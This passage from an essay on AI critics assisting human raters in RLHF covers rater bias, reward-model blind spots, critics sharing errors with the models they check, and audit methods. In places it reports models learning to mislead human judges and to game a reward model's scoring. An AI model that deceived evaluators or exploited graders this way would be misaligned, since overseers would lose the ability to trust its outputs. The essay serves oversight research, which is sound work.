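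Neither study measured the effect of critiques. If critiques have a similar effect, a rater who has read hundreds of comments about missing details might come to treat completeness as the main standard, even when no critique is present. This could be useful learning, since critics do find real flaws that people overlook, but it could also leave raters with a bias that persists after the critic that caused it is no longer used.

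### From ratings to a reward model

AI help can make human labels better for training. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) had the same annotators choose the better of two answers with three levels of help, each on a different set of examples. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the same reward model on each set of choices.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
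|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The notes described the task, listed the qualities a good answer should have and gave guidelines for judging that particular pair, so an AI helped set the criteria. The reward model improved, but the notes alone added only 0.7 points. When the researchers checked beforehand that the three sets of examples were about equally useful for training, the scores differed by almost as much, up to 0.6 points.

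The full protocol made a clearer difference. It required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run and check code, but forbade them from relying entirely on a model's judgement. Much of this help gave annotators evidence to weigh, which may explain why it worked better than notes about what to look for. None of the annotators saw critiques, and the average score does not show whether the reward model got worse at noticing any particular kind of flaw.

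Skywork's method also shows how early labels can steer later ones. After each round, the researchers compared the reward model's predictions with human-checked labels. The program fetched up to eight similar pairs of answers for AI labelling when a prediction was wrong, but only one when it was right with 90% confidence. If people and the reward model both miss a kind of flaw, the predictions match the labels and the program collects little further data about that flaw. In a later stage without people, the program kept many pairs without relabelling them because the reward model's predictions matched their existing labels. This stage supplied most of the 26 million pairs used for the final models.

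*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a language model trained with one of Skywork's reward models and no new human ratings. Any blind spot in Skywork's labels could therefore affect models from other developers, who never hired the annotators or saw the help they received.

Omissions do more direct damage when a model learns from the text of the critiques. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove a necessary correction from each of a set of human-written critiques of video captions. A model trained on the complete critiques picked the better of two captions 89.8% of the time. A model trained on the incomplete ones did so 56.6% of the time, little better than guessing, and also wrote worse critiques. A model trained on critiques with false corrections picked the better caption 47.1% of the time.

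These changes were drastic, because every critique with something to correct lost a correction or gained a false one. The researchers also did not test removing one kind of correction from all the critiques, which would better resemble a critic with a blind spot. In that case, the damage might be limited to the errors the critic never mentions.

### From the reward model to the next model

Language models can learn to exploit what raters overlook. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that RLHF made a model better at convincing people that its reading comprehension and programming answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The people judging the answers had limited time and no critic. A critic that flagged the convincing errors would weaken the incentive to produce them. The incentive would remain for errors that the critic misses,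 and it would grow if critiques made raters less likely to look for those errors.

The same can happen without human raters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated graders, describes an experiment in which a model learned from a reward model that scored its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Much of what the model had learned was therefore a way of writing that scored well.

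The best test of a critic's effect would be to train one model on ratings from people who have the critic's help and another on ratings from people who don't. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* calls this the ideal evaluation. The CriticGPT researchers did not run it because of the expense, but they warned that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". Saunders and colleagues had also left training on assisted ratings as a next step. Nobody seems to have published the comparison since.

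Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share, as the peer review example showed. Such a bias can make the worse of two answers win most comparisons.

If a misstatement in one answer is more serious than a missing detail in the other, raters who notice both flaws choose the better answer. Raters who notice only one flaw choose the answer without it, and raters who notice neither pick at random. If noticing one flaw doesn't affect the chance of noticing the other, unaided raters in the invented example choose the better answer 62.5% of the time. Assisted raters choose it only 31% of the time, although they notice slightly more flaws overall. More ratings from assisted raters would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

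*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared an assistant trained on human labels with one trained on labels that a Claude model had produced without human supervision. The two did equally well on average, but the source of the labels changed what each was good at. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. However, another Claude-based reward model did the scoring, and it may have favoured answers that a related model would rate highly.

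*RLTHF* (2025) compares AI labels, human labels and a mixture of the two. On a set of conversations, the model trained on human labels had a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 49.2% for the one trained on GPT-4o's labels. The mixture did better than either, even though people labelled only the 6% of examples where the AI's labels were likely to need correction. But in both experiments, people and AI produced their labels separately, so the results do not show how seeing a critique affects a person's ratings.

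### Flaws a critic detects but does not mention

A critic can leave out a flaw because it didn't detect it, or because it detected a problem but didn't put it into words. Saunders and colleagues devised a test to distinguish these cases. They had a model write two answers to a question, then chose between the answers in two ways. The first method used the probability the model assigned to each answer having a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model has useful information that its critiques leave out.

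The first method picked better summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The researchers found a similar gap on the logical formulas described earlier, but choosing by critique worked better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap therefore depends on the task, and the researchers saw no clear sign that larger models would close it in general.

Some of the gap may not involve specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize a contractor's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to have flaws, without identifying a particular one. They also acknowledge that critiques can't help with problems a model can't put into words. A developer could reduce this problem by having unaided raters check answers that the model rates as probably flawed but doesn't critique convincingly.

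Later research suggests that what a model mentions depends partly on its instructions. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on questions with false premises. The models seldom pointed out the false premise unless told to check for errors, but with that instruction, GPT-4.1 identified 73.2% of them. Critics are already told to look for flaws, so they should do better than ordinary assistants, but they might still miss a kind of flaw that a more specific instruction would bring out.

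Models that reason at length before answering can also correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into a model's reasoning, and the model sometimes still gave the right answer. It recovered in fewer than 2% of cases when the error was its own. A silent correction suggests that the model has information a critic could use, but models rarely seem to correct their own errors this way, and those errors matter most in training.

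A model can also have the opposite problem, pointing to the right passage without being able to tell whether it is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. When a model called both notes wrong, its reasoning about the flawed note pointed to the erroneous sentence 70% of the time on average. In 38% of these pairs, it pointed to the relevant sentence in both notes. Such a critic would seem good at finding errors if tested only on flawed notes, but it would give raters many false complaints about sound ones.

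### Blind spots that critics share with the models they review

A critic would be least useful if it missed the same errors that the answering model makes. In both OpenAI projects, the critic and the answering model were closely related. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write both answers and critiques, expecting that it could detect any mistake as a critic that it could detect when answering. Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, the study's versions of ChatGPT and their reward models from the same partly trained model. Besides sharing knowledge, models this closely related may have the same gaps in it.

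*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models corrected errors in outside text but missed the same errors in their own output. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the average "blind spot rate", a measure of how far correction falls when the error seems to be the model's own, was 64.5% across 14 models. Adding a word such as "But" to the model's output prompted some corrections, so the models had at least part of the ability to correct themselves.

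That result is fairly reassuring about critics, because a critic usually reads an answer as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* recommends reviewing work in a separate session for this reason. But a new session can't help if the model doesn't recognize the error at all.

Evidence on natural errors is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could check solutions to difficult maths problems, including their own. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, as we would expect if a model overlooks the kinds of errors it makes. But GPT-5 also caught its smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been hard to find. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest checker and could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions.

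*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, found that only two of the critics did better on their own reasoning than on other models'. Some of the best critics overall did substantially worse on their own reasoning. The critics are smaller than the leading models, and the size of this difference varied widely between them.

Models may also share blind spots because they learn from similar text. In *M-GATE* (2026), models that translated well were close to chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and they missed real errors more often than they raised false alarms. The paper suggests that a model trained on everyday writing treats the errors common in that writing as normal. If that is right, a critic from another company, trained on similar text, could accept the same errors.

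### Grading without raters

Some developers now avoid narrowing human raters' attention by leaving people out of the rating. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trained a critic for writing tasks on scores from an AI judge, gpt-oss-120B, and checked the judge's rankings on 200 prompts using Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes training on criteria written for each prompt. These projects and *Rufus-Air* show that models can be trained without new human ratings, but a few published methods cannot show how common this has become.

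Without human raters, the AI grader's choice of flaws becomes the standard. In the invented example, an AI working alone would penalize 80% of the missing details and 10% of the misstatements, so a missing detail would be eight times as likely to be penalized as a misstatement. With assisted raters, it was 3.4 times as likely. Even a rater whose attention has narrowed can therefore correct some of the critic's imbalance.

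AI graders can also rate a model trained to satisfy them more favorably than people do. In the project with prompt-level criteria, a majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model to the original in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. A majority of human judges preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. People therefore also saw an improvement, but a smaller one. The human judges were not experts, and the test was small.

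A developer can use a rubric, a list of criteria an answer should meet, to direct a grader to flaws it would not raise by itself, but the grader must still recognize them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialized systems that apply rubrics more cheaply. The language models made nearly all of the errors that one specialized system made with high confidence, and both gave lower grades than people did. Some of these errors may reflect conventions that human graders followed but the rubric did not state, in which case a clearer rubric would help more than a different grader.

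### Checking what raters still find

The most direct safeguard is to have people rate a random sample of answers without critiques. The developer can then check that the reported flaws are valid and compare how often raters with and without critiques report each kind. Comparing only the total number of flaws would miss the problem in a case like the invented example, where the total would look normal.

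Detecting a large shift takes only a small sample. A developer would need about 46 known flaws of that kind in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 23%, and about 1,600 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%. Both figures assume that each flaw is an independent observation, so an audit with several flaws per answer would need more.

If critiques change raters' criteria over time, raters who normally use the critic may apply those changed criteria to the unaided sample too. The audit would then underestimate the critic's influence. Raters who have never used the critic would give a better baseline.

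Auditing a small sample measures a shift in the weights but does little to correct it. If unaided raters supplied 20% of the training ratings in the example, a missing detail would still count 2.6 times as much as a misstatement. If they supplied half, it would count 1.8 times as much. A developer who found such a shift would do better to improve the critic on misstatements or ask raters to search for them separately.

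Comparing critiques with unaided human comments could show where the critic needs improvement. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a method that developers could adapt. GPT-5.5 turns people's feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist of three to seven points, then matches each point to at most one claim in a model's critique. The score is

2 × matched points / (claims in the critique + points on the checklist)

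If a critique makes four claims and two of them match a checklist of five points, the score is 4/9, or 0.44. For an audit, it would be more useful to know which three points the critique missed, and whether they tend to be of the same kind. A developer should have people check some of the matches, because GPT-5.5 could overlook the same points as the critic.

Planted flaws that the critic misses can show whether raters are still searching. OpenAI had contractors plant bugs to train CriticGPT, but a developer can also plant them in ordinary rating work and count how many of them the raters find. Unaided raters need to judge the same answers for comparison, as in the experiments described earlier. Inserted errors can differ from natural ones, as the reasoning models' very different recovery rates suggest.

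Another test is to withhold a correct comment from some critiques at random. If unaided raters find a flaw 50% of the time, but raters who see the rest of the critique find it only 20% of the time, the critique has narrowed their attention. This test uses natural flaws, but only ones that the critic can detect. It would also lower the quality of some ratings, so the developer should keep those out of the training data or restore the missing comment before the rater submits a final score.

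Using critics from different model families could widen the range of flaws that raters see, but the benefit depends on how differently the critics fail. If two critics each flag 10% of misstatements independently, together they flag 19%, which would raise detection in the example from 23% to 30%, still well below the unaided 50%. Raising assisted detection above the unaided rate would take at least six independent critics, and raters would have far more comments to check.

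Real critics are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Choosing another developer's model may help less than *Correlated Errors* suggests, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. These two studies may disagree because *Correlated Errors* used multiple-choice questions, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used choices between answers. A developer should therefore measure which flaws each critic misses before relying on a second one to find them.

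Developers also need to repeat these checks whenever they replace the critic. If raters report fewer misstatements after an update, the language model may have improved, or the new critic may mention misstatements less often. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies a similar problem with AI judges, which researchers deliberately changed by substituting a smaller model or telling the same model to be stricter. With a critic, the developer can keep a fixed set of old answers and have new raters judge them with the new critic's help. Because those answers have not changed, a fall in the misstatements reported in them would point to the critic or the raters.
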